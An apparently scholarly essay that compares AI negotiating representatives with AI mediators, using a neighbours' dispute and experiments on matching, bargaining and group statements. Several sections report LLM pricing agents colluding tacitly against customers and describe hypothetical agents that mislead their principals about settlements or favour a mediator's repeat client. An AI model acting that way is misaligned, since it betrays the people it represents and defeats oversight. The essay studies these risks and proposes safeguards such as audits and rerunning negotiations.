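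Some groups had no AI. In others, each member had an AI helper that sent private messages. In the rest, the whole group shared one that wrote in the common chat. Both kinds used GPT-5 and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The AI didn't know the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't just work out the answer.

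Every member chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with private helpers, 26 of 46 groups with a shared helper, and 15 of 46 groups without AI. With so few groups, either kind of AI could really be better than the other by as much as 20 percentage points, despite the tie.

The two kinds of helper seemed to help in slightly different ways. Groups with a shared helper revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private helpers and 1.7 for groups without AI. Only the difference between 2.3 and 1.7 was statistically significant. Groups with private helpers spent less of their discussion repeating what everyone already knew. Participants found the shared helper more usable.

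But the members of each group wanted the same thing, because they earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate. Nobody gained by hiding a fact, and a private helper had no reason to protect its user from the others. Ana's representative, by contrast, has a reason to keep quiet about the parking space. The experiment is most useful as a baseline, because it compares private and shared help when people's interests don't conflict.

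### Free bargaining or a fixed rule

A third party can also help without any conversation, by running a mechanism. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares this with free bargaining. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as agents in markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries, each with five applicants and five places. In some runs, the agents on both sides exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. In others, each applicant's agent submitted one ranking and a mechanism made the matches. Both kinds of run used the same models and preferences, and every agent knew everyone's preferences.

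One of the mechanisms, deferred acceptance, can match applicants to jobs. Every applicant applies to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A company can drop the applicant it is holding if one it prefers applies. The process ends when every applicant either has a place or has nowhere left to apply.

If everyone is honest, deferred acceptance produces a stable result, meaning that no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the match they got. Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each setting, and deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86. Agents that bargained with randomly assigned partners in each round reached stable matches in at most 60. Agents that could choose whom to approach also usually did worse than deferred acceptance, but in three settings they reached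 stable matches in 99 or 100 trials.

Another mechanism lets applicants choose in a random order. It was efficient in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% for bargaining with assigned partners. But efficiency here means only that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. The companies' wishes don't count, so this is a poor model for a mediator that owes both sides the same care.

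The mechanisms also affected whether the agents reported their true preferences. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant risks nothing by trying a popular company first, because the next company on the list can still drop someone to make room. In comparable markets, AI agents gave their true rankings about 95% of the time and people about 55%. Under an older rule, once used for school places in Boston, acceptances are final, so applicants rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. The AI agents often misreported their preferences under this rule, and those that did often got a better match.

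AI representatives may therefore follow a good rule more reliably than people do, but also exploit a bad one more thoroughly. Under Adjusted Winner, Ben gains by hiding how much he wants the parking space, so the rule would be risky to use with capable representatives that could guess each other's priorities.

The rule also has to be easy enough for the agents to understand. Under a more complicated mechanism called top trading cycles, an agent never gains by being dishonest, but Gemini's agents were honest only about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.2's agents were less honest when the instructions described a job market than when they described school places, even though the underlying problem was the same. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, so stronger settings or newer models might make fewer of these mistakes.

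### One draft and two votes

Human mediators already combine the two arrangements in a method called the single negotiating text. The mediator writes a draft agreement, each side criticises it, and the mediator revises it until both can accept it. Neither side makes offers of its own. A neutral AI mediator could write the drafts, and Ana's and Ben's AI representatives could judge them.

Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated this with simple programs. Each contract could include or omit any of 100 clauses, giving about 10^30 possible contracts, and the value of a clause depended on which others were included. The mediator started with a random draft and changed one clause at a time. Each agent then compared the new draft with the last one both had accepted.

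The neighbours' dispute shows how this can get stuck. Suppose the mediator first splits every issue evenly, then proposes two changes, one after the other.

| Draft | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Split every issue evenly | 50 | 50 |
| Give Ben the whole parking space | 45 | 75 |
| Also give Ana all the quiet she wants | 75 | 65 |

Both neighbours prefer the last draft to the first, but Ana loses 5 points at the middle step. If her agent rejects every loss, both neighbours stay at 50 points. Changing the order doesn't help, because Ben would lose 10 points if Ana got the quiet first, and his agent would refuse.

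A flexible agent sometimes accepts a loss in the hope of a larger gain later. In the simulations, it accepted a loss of *d* points with this probability:

*P* = *e*^(−*d*/*T*)

The number *T*, called the temperature, falls during the negotiation, so the agent gradually becomes less likely to accept a loss. Ana's agent would accept the 5-point loss 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 8% of the time at a temperature of 2.

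Suppose Ana's agent accepts. Ben now has 75 points, and the next draft would reduce that to 65. If his agent is stubborn, it refuses, and Ana is left with 45 points, less than she started with, because her agent gave up the parking space and received nothing for it.

Klein and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. The table gives each agent's result as a percentage of the best it could have achieved, with Ana's agent first.

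| | Ben's agent is stubborn | Ben's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is stubborn | 73, 74 | 99, 51 |
| Ana's agent is flexible | 51, 99 | 84, 84 |

Ana's agent does better by being stubborn, whatever Ben's agent does. The same is true of Ben's agent, so Ana and Ben each end up with about 73 when they could have had 84. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A flexible agent could watch how its opponent votes and turn stubborn if necessary, but it takes several hundred drafts to tell a stubborn opponent from a flexible one. In the simulations, 40% to 60% of the final gain was already settled after the first 100 drafts.

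The solution was to make the mediator flexible while the agents stayed stubborn. Each agent now marked its vote as strong or weak, and the mediator could keep a draft if one side strongly supported it and the other only weakly objected. The mediator also sometimes pursued drafts that the votes had rejected, though less often over time. In the neighbours' case, Ben's strong yes to the parking space would outweigh Ana's weak no, and then Ana's strong yes to the quiet would outweigh Ben's weak no. They would end with 75 and 65 points. In the simulations, the two agents' combined result was about 99% of the best possible.

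Ben could still cheat by calling every vote strong. The mediator would still give him the parking space, but his exaggerated objection would stop Ana from getting the quiet. When an agent that always exaggerated faced an honest one, the exaggerator got 93% of its best result and the honest agent got 66%. Klein and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how far either side could get ahead in contested votes. With a maximum lead of three, the honest agent got 81% and the exaggerator 78%, because the exaggerator used up its wins on clauses that hardly mattered to it.

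A limit like this works only in a long negotiation. Ana and Ben have only two contested changes, so Ben could win the first, block the second and never reach the limit. Ana's right to reject the final deal wouldn't help much either, since the deal would still give her 45 points, more than the 40 she gets by walking away.

The flexible agents in the simulations also needed about 800 drafts to settle. No neighbour would read that many, but a representative could vote on them in minutes. It would only have to pick the draft its principal would prefer from each pair, which is easier than assigning points to every issue. However, if it judged pairs as inaccurately as the agents in Project Swap did, it would approve many changes that its principal would refuse.

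A mediator that understands the dispute needs far fewer drafts than one that changes clauses at random. It could propose both swaps together, moving the neighbours straight from 50 points each to 75 and 65, and even stubborn agents would accept. Chen and colleagues use a language model as the mediator in their simulated mediations and allow only five rounds of dialogue in the bargaining stage.

### When the representatives write the drafts

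On Habermolt, a public website for group discussions, AI representatives write the drafts as well as voting on them. The site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions by May 2026, when the paper *Habermolt* described the project.

An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges its information sufficient to represent the user. It writes a short opinion from its notes, reads the other agents' opinions and may propose a group statement. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner, as in the Habermas Machine. When someone adds a statement, the site puts it in the middle of each agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders its ranking, so the winner can change at any time.

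The user does not have to be present for any of this, or even know that the discussion exists. A user who has time can ask for an interview on a particular topic before the agent writes anything.

Agents that wrote opinions without a topic interview tended to write much the same thing as each other. On a scale where 1 means essentially identical, the average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 when agents wrote unattended and 0.649 when they wrote after a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). Longer notes about a user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive either.

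The likely explanation is that the agents filled gaps in their notes with what a language model would typically write. If so, 54 people could appear to agree when their agents had mostly repeated one model's view. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who make time for one may already have more unusual views. Similarity is also an imperfect sign of misrepresentation, because people may really agree.

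### Ten ways to write a group statement

The researchers then compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. In the simplest, a single model read all the opinions and wrote the statement, much as a mediator would. The test therefore compared a mediator with representatives, although no people judged the results.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored statements from ten discussions. To measure how representative a statement was, they predicted whether each participant would prefer it to the plain statement written by a single model. They also rated how actionable it was, from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (close to a draft law). The table shows four of the ten methods, with GPT's score first and Claude's second.

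| Method | Preferred to the plain statement | Actionable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes a plain statement | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Representatives write and rank | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 options, representatives rank | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |

The representatives' statements scored higher on the first measure, and the specific single-model statements scored higher on the second. *Habermolt* describes this as a trade-off. The bland statement about a safe and pleasant street would win wide support but give the city little guidance, while "Close the street to cars on Saturdays from May" would be easy to act on but lose some supporters.

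The trade-off is plausible, but the two judges differed on how severe it was. In GPT's judgments, participants usually liked the specific statement less than the plain one. In Claude's, they preferred the specific statement 87% of the time, nearly as often as they preferred the representatives' statement. If Claude's judgments are right, a mediator could be much more specific and lose very little approval. Asking the participants would be an easy way to settle this.

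Both judges also predicted each person's preferences from the agents' notes and opinions. If an agent had misunderstood its user, the judges would reward a statement for matching the misunderstanding.

The last row of the table combines the two arrangements, with one model drafting statements and the representatives voting on them. It did worst of the four on representativeness. This isn't strong evidence against the combination, because the researchers told the drafting model to write statements with different policy directions that would appeal to different coalitions. A mediator looking for common ground would have had different instructions.

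### Hardly anyone corrects their agent

Habermolt lets users edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements, and emails them weekly about the action most likely to have misrepresented them. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

Some of the people who didn't ask for changes may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. Those who did ask often wanted their agent to sound less certain. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The site's instructions may be part of the reason agents sounded too certain, because they told agents to open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however" and not present both sides. The instructions were meant to stop agents from being bland, but they could easily make a person's moderate view sound extreme.

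Asking an agent for a correction didn't always work. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point in its new version but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction to an agent's notes affects only what it writes afterward, so the user has to find and fix its earlier opinions one by one.

Ana would probably watch her representative more closely than Habermolt users watch theirs, since she would notice if it agreed that she should pay for the whole fence, while a Habermolt user who is misrepresented doesn't have to pay anything. The low revision rate therefore may not carry over to private disputes, but it is a bad sign for any plan to have agents represent each citizen in hundreds of public discussions.

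### What would a fair comparison look like?

In a fair comparison, representatives and mediators would have the same model, information and time, and the people in dispute would have the same stakes under both arrangements. Existing comparisons meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Study | Model | Information | Time | Stakes for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | Same | Same | Same minimum of five minutes | Same bonus |
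| Hoshino and colleagues | Same | Same | Up to 30 rounds, or one ranking | None |
| *Habermolt*, ten methods | Mostly the same | Same opinions | Weeks, or one attempt | None |

Only Córdova and colleagues meet all four, but their participants had no conflict to resolve. OwnYourAI's account doesn't give enough detail to judge the couples' experiment. Klein and colleagues used a mediator in every simulation, so they compared different kinds of agents and mediators rather than the two arrangements.

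Researchers comparing representatives with mediators would need two versions of the experiment. In the first, they would give every AI the same list of Ana's priorities and compare how well the AIs use it. In the second, people would decide for themselves what to reveal. Ana may be more open with her own representative than with a mediator that also talks to Ben, and researchers should also measure that difference.

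People should also have the same authority over the outcome in both arrangements. If Ana can reject a mediator's proposal but not her representative's deal, she may prefer the mediator because she has a veto. The couples' experiment suggests that people should talk to each other the same amount in both arrangements, too. A third group could have representatives who vote on a mediator's drafts, and a fourth could have no AI.

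Having the same people try every arrangement can make such a test more precise. Zhu and colleagues did this in their trading game and surveyed players after each kind of AI help. Players appeared under animal names such as "Bear", which made it harder for them to bring in a reputation from outside the game. Trying every arrangement works for a game with chips, but Ana and Ben can settle their real dispute only once, and an unpleasant first attempt would affect the second.

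Researchers studying real disputes would therefore have to assign each pair to one arrangement at random. If 70% of pairs reached agreement under one arrangement and 80% under the other, they would need about 290 pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly five times as many as in the basketball jersey experiment. They would need only about 64 pairs per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in how fair people found the result, if they averaged each pair's two ratings.

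## Who could collude with whom?

In the neighbours' dispute so far, the two representatives have been opponents and the mediator has been honest, but neither is guaranteed. Collusion is secret or tacit (never discussed) cooperation that benefits those who cooperate at the expense of outsiders or someone they owe a duty to. The table gives three ways it could happen to Ana and Ben, and a fourth case that has the same result without any cooperation.

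| Who cooperates | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The two representatives | Ana and Ben | Both agents settle for a quick even split because their suppliers earn a fee per settlement |
| The representatives, for both neighbours | An outsider | Ben agrees to practise on the far side of his house, next to Carla's bedroom |
| The mediator and one party | The other party | The mediator favours Ben's landlord, who sends it hundreds of disputes a year |
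| Nobody, but everyone uses one model | Possibly everyone | Both agents propose an even split out of habit and miss the better trade |

### Side deals between representatives

Suppose the companies that supply the neighbours' agents earn a fee for every dispute they settle. If one neighbour gave way on music and the other on parking, each would get 70 points, but finding that swap takes time. After two messages, the agents instead split every issue evenly, which gives each neighbour 50 points, and each agent tells its principal that the other side would not concede more. This collusion requires both agents, because if only Ana's rushed to settle, Ben's could still propose the swap.

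Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in 1986) gave economists their standard model of such side deals. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The owner can't tell whether good output came from hard work or from easy conditions, but the supervisor sometimes can. When conditions are easy, the worker can slack off and still collect the pay for hard work if the supervisor claims to have nothing to report, so the worker shares the gain with the supervisor. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a variant in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to look.

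Ana's representative is in the supervisor's position, since she relies on it to find out what Ben would accept. Suppose the fence costs $1,200 and their representatives are about to agree that Ana will pay $800. Her representative then discovers that Ben would pay the whole bill rather than walk away. Ben's side could offer it up to $800 to keep quiet, since that is what Ben would save. If Ana pays her representative a flat fee, it gains nothing by telling her.

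The remedy in Tirole's model is to pay the representative at least as much for reporting honestly as it would get for staying silent. Ana might have to promise her representative $800 for the discovery, which would use up everything she saved. But secret payments are awkward to arrange, and if half the money were lost in the process, a reward of $400 would be enough. The remedy makes supervision more expensive even when it works. Tirole argues that side deals can considerably reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

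An AI's supplier might want a bribe, even though the AI itself has no use for one. Agents that met in thousands of disputes could also trade concessions across them. Ana's agent could give way to Ben's in their dispute over a fence, and Ben's agent could return the favour when the two agents represent other people. This is mostly speculation so far. The main experiments on AI collusion involve pricing agents, which raise prices to benefit the sellers they represent, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would betray the people they represent.

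### Cooperation that the clients want

Agents who go easy on each other can also be good for their clients. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) argues that hostile clients can use lawyers to make a credible promise to cooperate, although the usual complaint is that lawyers prolong conflicts because they profit from them. Both clients may prefer an honest exchange of information, but neither dares to go first. If each openly hires a lawyer with a reputation for cooperation, each can expect the other side to behave, because the lawyers would lose future business by cheating. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, an experimental follow-up, describes this as a way to cooperate "where the clients themselves would not otherwise trust each other".

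Reputation could also solve the prisoner's dilemma in Klein and colleagues' simulations. If each agent's reputation is worth more than the outcome of one negotiation, both agents have a reason to stay flexible.

This differs from collusion mainly in what the clients know and how well they do. Ana chose a cooperative lawyer, knows how that lawyer works, and does better than she would with two lawyers who fought over everything. With the quick even split, her agent misleads her and she does worse. A useful test is whether the agents could describe their cooperation to both clients and keep their jobs. Passing it doesn't protect Carla, because Ana and Ben might both be happy with where the music is going.

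The relationships that make lawyers trustworthy to each other also make side deals easier. Two lawyers who expect to meet in fifty more cases may lose more by angering each other than by disappointing one client. AI agents pose a further difficulty because their behaviour depends partly on private instructions. "Therapist 2.0", the agent in the MIT competition that built rapport in order to exploit it, would have seemed like a cooperative lawyer. Ben could rely on an AI's reputation only if he could check both the model and Ana's instructions to it.

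### Sellers that keep prices high without talking

Most of the evidence on collusion against outsiders comes from simulated markets, where the outsiders are customers. Sellers benefit when all prices are high, but each can gain by undercutting the rest, so prices stay high only if the sellers refrain from doing so. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a four-seller market in which each seller earns 0.20 per round if all charge the monopoly price, the price that maximises their combined profit. If one cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

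In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can collude on prices. The programs used Q-learning, which finds by trial and error which action works best in each situation. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and when one cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own before both returned to the high price. But the programs needed long training and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real companies would use them.

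Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents one product each and had them set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. It did not know how demand worked or that its rival was an AI, and the two could not exchange messages. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

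The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales, the agents averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. When the instructions instead warned against undermining profitability, the agents charged considerably more, in some runs more than the monopoly price. The researchers repeated the version with the profitability warning in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, and the average was 1.79, 22% above the competitive price.

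The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues returned the simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a higher price. Nobody had told the agents to collude, and a shopkeeper using one might never suspect that it was colluding. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no.

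Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents ran two companies that could both make the same two products. Without communicating, each company withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This is much like Ana giving up the parking space and Ben giving up the late-night music. Training agents to find such trades could help more neighbours reach deals that benefit them both, but it could also lead more sellers to divide markets and raise prices for customers.

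### When the high prices collapse

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied a similar market one feature at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents used an open model based on DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents took future profits into account, while short-sighted agents considered only the current round.

| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
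| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Instructions about patience may have to be drastic to have an effect. When Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price barely changed.

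The results for larger markets are less reassuring than they look in the table. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. In Lee's market, which seems to have the same demand and costs, it is 1.33 for four sellers. By that standard, the four patient agents charged about 23% too much. For five sellers, the same formula gives about 1.31, and their agents charged roughly 15% more than that.

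Adding a third seller did make a difference with other models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) measured the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents captured 98% with two sellers and 36% with three. GPT-5 agents' share fell from 56% to 27%.

How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up pricing near cost in such a market. Language models kept prices high when they were given the full price history and set a price every round. When they were given only a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, their prices drifted towards the competitive level.

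### A mediator with a regular customer

Suppose Ben's landlord takes over his side of the dispute. The landlord is a company that uses the same AI mediator in 5,000 disputes a year, and Ana will use it once. The mediator's supplier wants the company to renew its contract. If the mediator shifted each settlement by $20 in the company's favour, the company would gain $100,000 a year, and Ana would have no way of noticing. The company and the supplier would not need to discuss it, because the company could try several mediators and keep the one whose settlements it liked.

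Evidence from human arbitration suggests that this worry is reasonable. Alexander Colvin studied nearly 4,000 cases in the United States for *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011). He found that employees won less often, and received less, against employers that were repeat players, meaning that they used arbitration many times. Employees also did worse when the arbitrator had handled more than one case with the same employer.

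The first finding has innocent explanations, such as large employers having more experienced lawyers or settling the cases they expect to lose. The second looks more like favouritism, but it could also arise if employers chose arbitrators who already shared their views. Either way, the employee is worse off. A mediator can do less damage than an arbitrator because Ana can refuse its proposals, but she is likely to accept one that is only slightly tilted. (A mediator can also steer people with no customer to please, which is a separate problem.)

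### One model on every side

If Ana's and Ben's agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake without cooperating. Lee's experiment shows how strong such shared habits can be. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Both prices are above the monopoly level. In most of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices then fell to a level that was very profitable for the sellers. In four, they stayed at 3.00, which drove away so many customers that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

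Lee took the cheapest model from each of four companies and compared markets where all four sellers used the same model with markets where they used a mix of models. The table shows what share of the extra monopoly profit the sellers captured.

| Models used by the four sellers | Share captured |
|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% |
| Gemini only | 72% |
| DeepSeek only | 24% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
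| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One each of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT | 2% |

Using different models didn't reliably lower prices. Gemini's high opening price led its rivals to charge more, so some mixed markets were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they contained. Only the market with four different models was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market. Gemini gained less from the high prices than Claude or DeepSeek, because these rivals charged slightly less and took some of its customers. The seller that raises prices may therefore not be the one that profits most, which makes it harder to decide whom to blame.

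In the best-known real dispute about a shared algorithm, renters sued the software company RealPage and about 50 of the largest US apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. They alleged that RealPage's pricing software had enabled landlords to collude to raise rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million, citing an October 15 filing. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices. The court has not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

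Other cases continue. RealPage argues that its settlement with the federal government makes the claims of a group of states moot, but the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Nine states have separately settled with one landlord, LivCor, for $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District of Columbia's lawsuit (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

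The settlements leave open how the law would treat agents that keep prices high without an agreement, which Lee notes antitrust law generally requires. Landlords who knowingly share information through one supplier are closer to having an agreement than shopkeepers who each happen to buy the same chatbot, even if customers pay just as much in both cases.

### What would help?

Approval by the principal is the simplest safeguard, but it stops only deals that Ana can recognise as bad, and she can't recognise the quick even split as one. It also doesn't protect outsiders such as Carla, who have no vote. A seller, for example, would happily approve high prices.

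Readable records would help Ana more. If her agent tells her that Ben's side would go no further, she or someone she trusts can check whether her agent ever proposed anything else. But Lee and Park found that an agent's written reasoning is not enough of a safeguard by itself, so someone also has to examine the results. Agents might also communicate in ways that a person reading their messages would miss.

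Using different suppliers removes the most direct route to a side deal, in which one company controls both agents. It is a less reliable way to prevent collusion that comes from shared habits. Keppo and colleagues recommend using diverse algorithms, and their language models failed to collude with Q-learning programs. But the most collusive market in Lee's study combined models from two companies. Different models may also take longer than copies of one model to find a good trade.

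Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that it lowered prices, but Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a ban in the instructions failed but outside enforcement worked. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning reduced overcharging but did not eliminate it. When the damages a seller could expect to pay if caught were deducted, prices fell close to the competitive level. Adding an active new competitor lowered prices most. This fits Tirole's reasoning, since the two stronger remedies made collusion less profitable instead of asking agents to refrain from it.

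Penalties depend on auditing outcomes against a benchmark, such as the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price in a simulation, but a real regulator has to estimate it. Low profits don't prove that a market is competitive. In Lee's all-GPT markets, sellers earned less than they would have under competition, mainly because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

In a private dispute, AI makes it easier to audit a deal by rerunning the negotiation. Ana and Ben could give the same briefings to agents from other suppliers and run the talks twenty times, whereas two human lawyers couldn't forget the case and start again. If most runs ended near 70 points each and the original deal gave them 50 each, they would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether the cause was collusion or incompetence.

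A slightly biased mediator is much harder to catch. If settlements in similar disputes typically vary by about $200, an auditor would need to compare about 1,570 of the landlord's disputes with the same number of others to have an 80% chance of detecting a $20 bias. Ana has only her own dispute to go on. The mediator's supplier probably has enough records, so requiring it to give them to an independent auditor would protect her better than any check she could do herself.

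## How could either AI steer people, and can a mediator be neutral?

A mediator can push people towards a particular settlement even if it has no regular customer to please, because it chooses the questions and writes the drafts. A representative mostly influences the person it represents, and it can do this just by agreeing with them.

### How a mediator shapes a deal

Suppose the AI mediator has found the swap of music for parking, and only the fence is still in dispute. It could draft any of these settlements.

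| Draft | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pays for the whole fence | 60 | 80 |
| Ana pays two thirds | 70 | 70 |
| They split the bill evenly | 75 | 65 |
| Ben pays for the whole fence | 90 | 50 |

Both neighbours do better under every draft than the 40 points each gets by walking away, so if they tend to accept the first reasonable draft they see, the mediator decides who gets up to 30 points. Being neutral could mean splitting the bill evenly, which leaves Ana 10 points ahead, or equalising the scores, which on a $1,200 fence costs Ana $200 more than an even split. If the mediator refuses to propose anything, the more stubborn neighbour will probably get the better deal.

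The mediator's questions can steer people before there is any draft. If it asks Ana how much she would pay towards the fence, she starts from the assumption that she will pay something. The mediator may also neglect things that don't fit into a deal, such as Ana's wish for an apology. *Mediation with a focus on discursive positioning* mentions a related criticism, that mediators who focus on reaching agreement select certain issues.

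Summaries can favour someone too. "Ben needs to practise, and Ana finds the noise annoying" presents his side as a need and hers as a mood. In *Disputing Neutrality When Mediation Empowerment Is Perceived as Bias*, Garcia, Vise and Whitaker analysed a videotaped small-claims mediation in which one party accused the mediator of bias. They show that ordinary techniques, including summarising stories and representing people's positions, can seem biased when a mediator applies them unequally. People rarely make such accusations during a hearing, though some leave thinking the mediator was unfair. A company that relied on complaints to detect bias in its AI mediator would therefore miss a lot of it.

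The mediator has the most control in a caucus, because Ana learns about Ben's position only from the mediator. If it tells her that Ben seems firm about the fence, she can't check. Coben (2015) complains in *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial* that in litigated cases the parties are "literally locked away from one another". Confidentiality makes a mediator useful in bargaining theory, but it also makes this steering hard to detect.

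### Can any mediator be neutral?

In *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality*, Izumi (2010) describes a small-claims case she observed. A carpet cleaner was suing a couple for $500, the unpaid half of his fee for drying out their flooded basement. He spoke first, calmly saying that the carpet had stayed wet because the couple had not kept the basement door open as he had told them to. The husband replied angrily that they had shut it only while they were preparing food. The cleaner was white, and the couple were of Asian descent and spoke with noticeable accents.

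The two mediators, both white, remarked to each other that the couple had failed to keep the door open. They never explored this in their private talks with either side, and they ended the mediation within an hour without an agreement. Izumi wondered whether race had influenced them. When she described the case to other mediation academics, one blamed poor skills, another blamed time pressure, and a third thought the mediators had found the cleaner more believable.

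Izumi argues that unconscious stereotypes can lead well-meaning mediators to favour one side, and that mediators do too little about it. She identifies four elements of neutrality: no conflict of interest, equal treatment of the parties in the process, no preference about the outcome, and no bias for or against either party. Some writers she cites call freedom from favouritism "impartiality" and use "neutrality" only for having no preference about the outcome. By those definitions, a mediator could be impartial between Ana and Ben but not neutral about how they divide the fence bill.

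It is hard to prove that implicit bias affected a particular case. In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick define implicit bias as an unconscious effect of social categories on behavior, and argue that researchers should not equate it with scores on psychological tests. Even if the two mediators had scored badly on such a test, we wouldn't know whether they would have believed a white couple. To find out, someone would have to repeat the mediation and change only the couple's ethnicity, which is impossible with human mediators but fairly easy with an AI.

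Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, trace the problem more to the conversation than to the mediator's mind. They recorded more than 30 community mediation sessions, interviewed 15 mediators, and studied neutrality as a way of managing the parties' stories. Their best-known claim is that the first story told frames the second. The first speaker says what the dispute is about and who caused it, and the second has to answer the charge before giving another account. This fits the carpet case, where the cleaner made the door an issue and the husband then had to defend himself about it. Similarly, the dispute between Ana and Ben is about noise if Ana speaks first, but it may be about a neighbour who never stops complaining if Ben does.

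An AI mediator could reduce this effect by collecting both stories privately before either neighbour hears the other's. But the model still has to read one first, and the order can affect its answers.

### Is a fair procedure enough?

Two law professors made influential arguments that settlement and mediation can hurt weaker parties. Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a poorer party may accept a bad settlement because they need the money now or can't afford a trial. A settlement tends to reflect that inequality, which a judge can do something to reduce. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), Trina Grillo criticised mandatory mediation in divorce cases. She thought mediators who discouraged anger and talk of past wrongs could harm women in particular, because women often felt pressure to put relationships before their own claims. An AI mediator that keeps telling Ana to focus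 on the future would similarly take away her best argument, the sleep she has already lost.

Defenders reply that a mediator can have opinions, as long as they treat both sides evenly, have no stake in the result and leave both sides free to refuse. One mediator interviewed for Civil Rights Mediation, a website about the practice, says "I am not neutral to injustice" but compares his refusal to take sides to an umpire's. Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, distinguishes mediators from people who use mediating skills to resolve conflicts but don't claim to be mediators. On this view, someone who wants a particular outcome may still be helpful, but should not call the work mediation.

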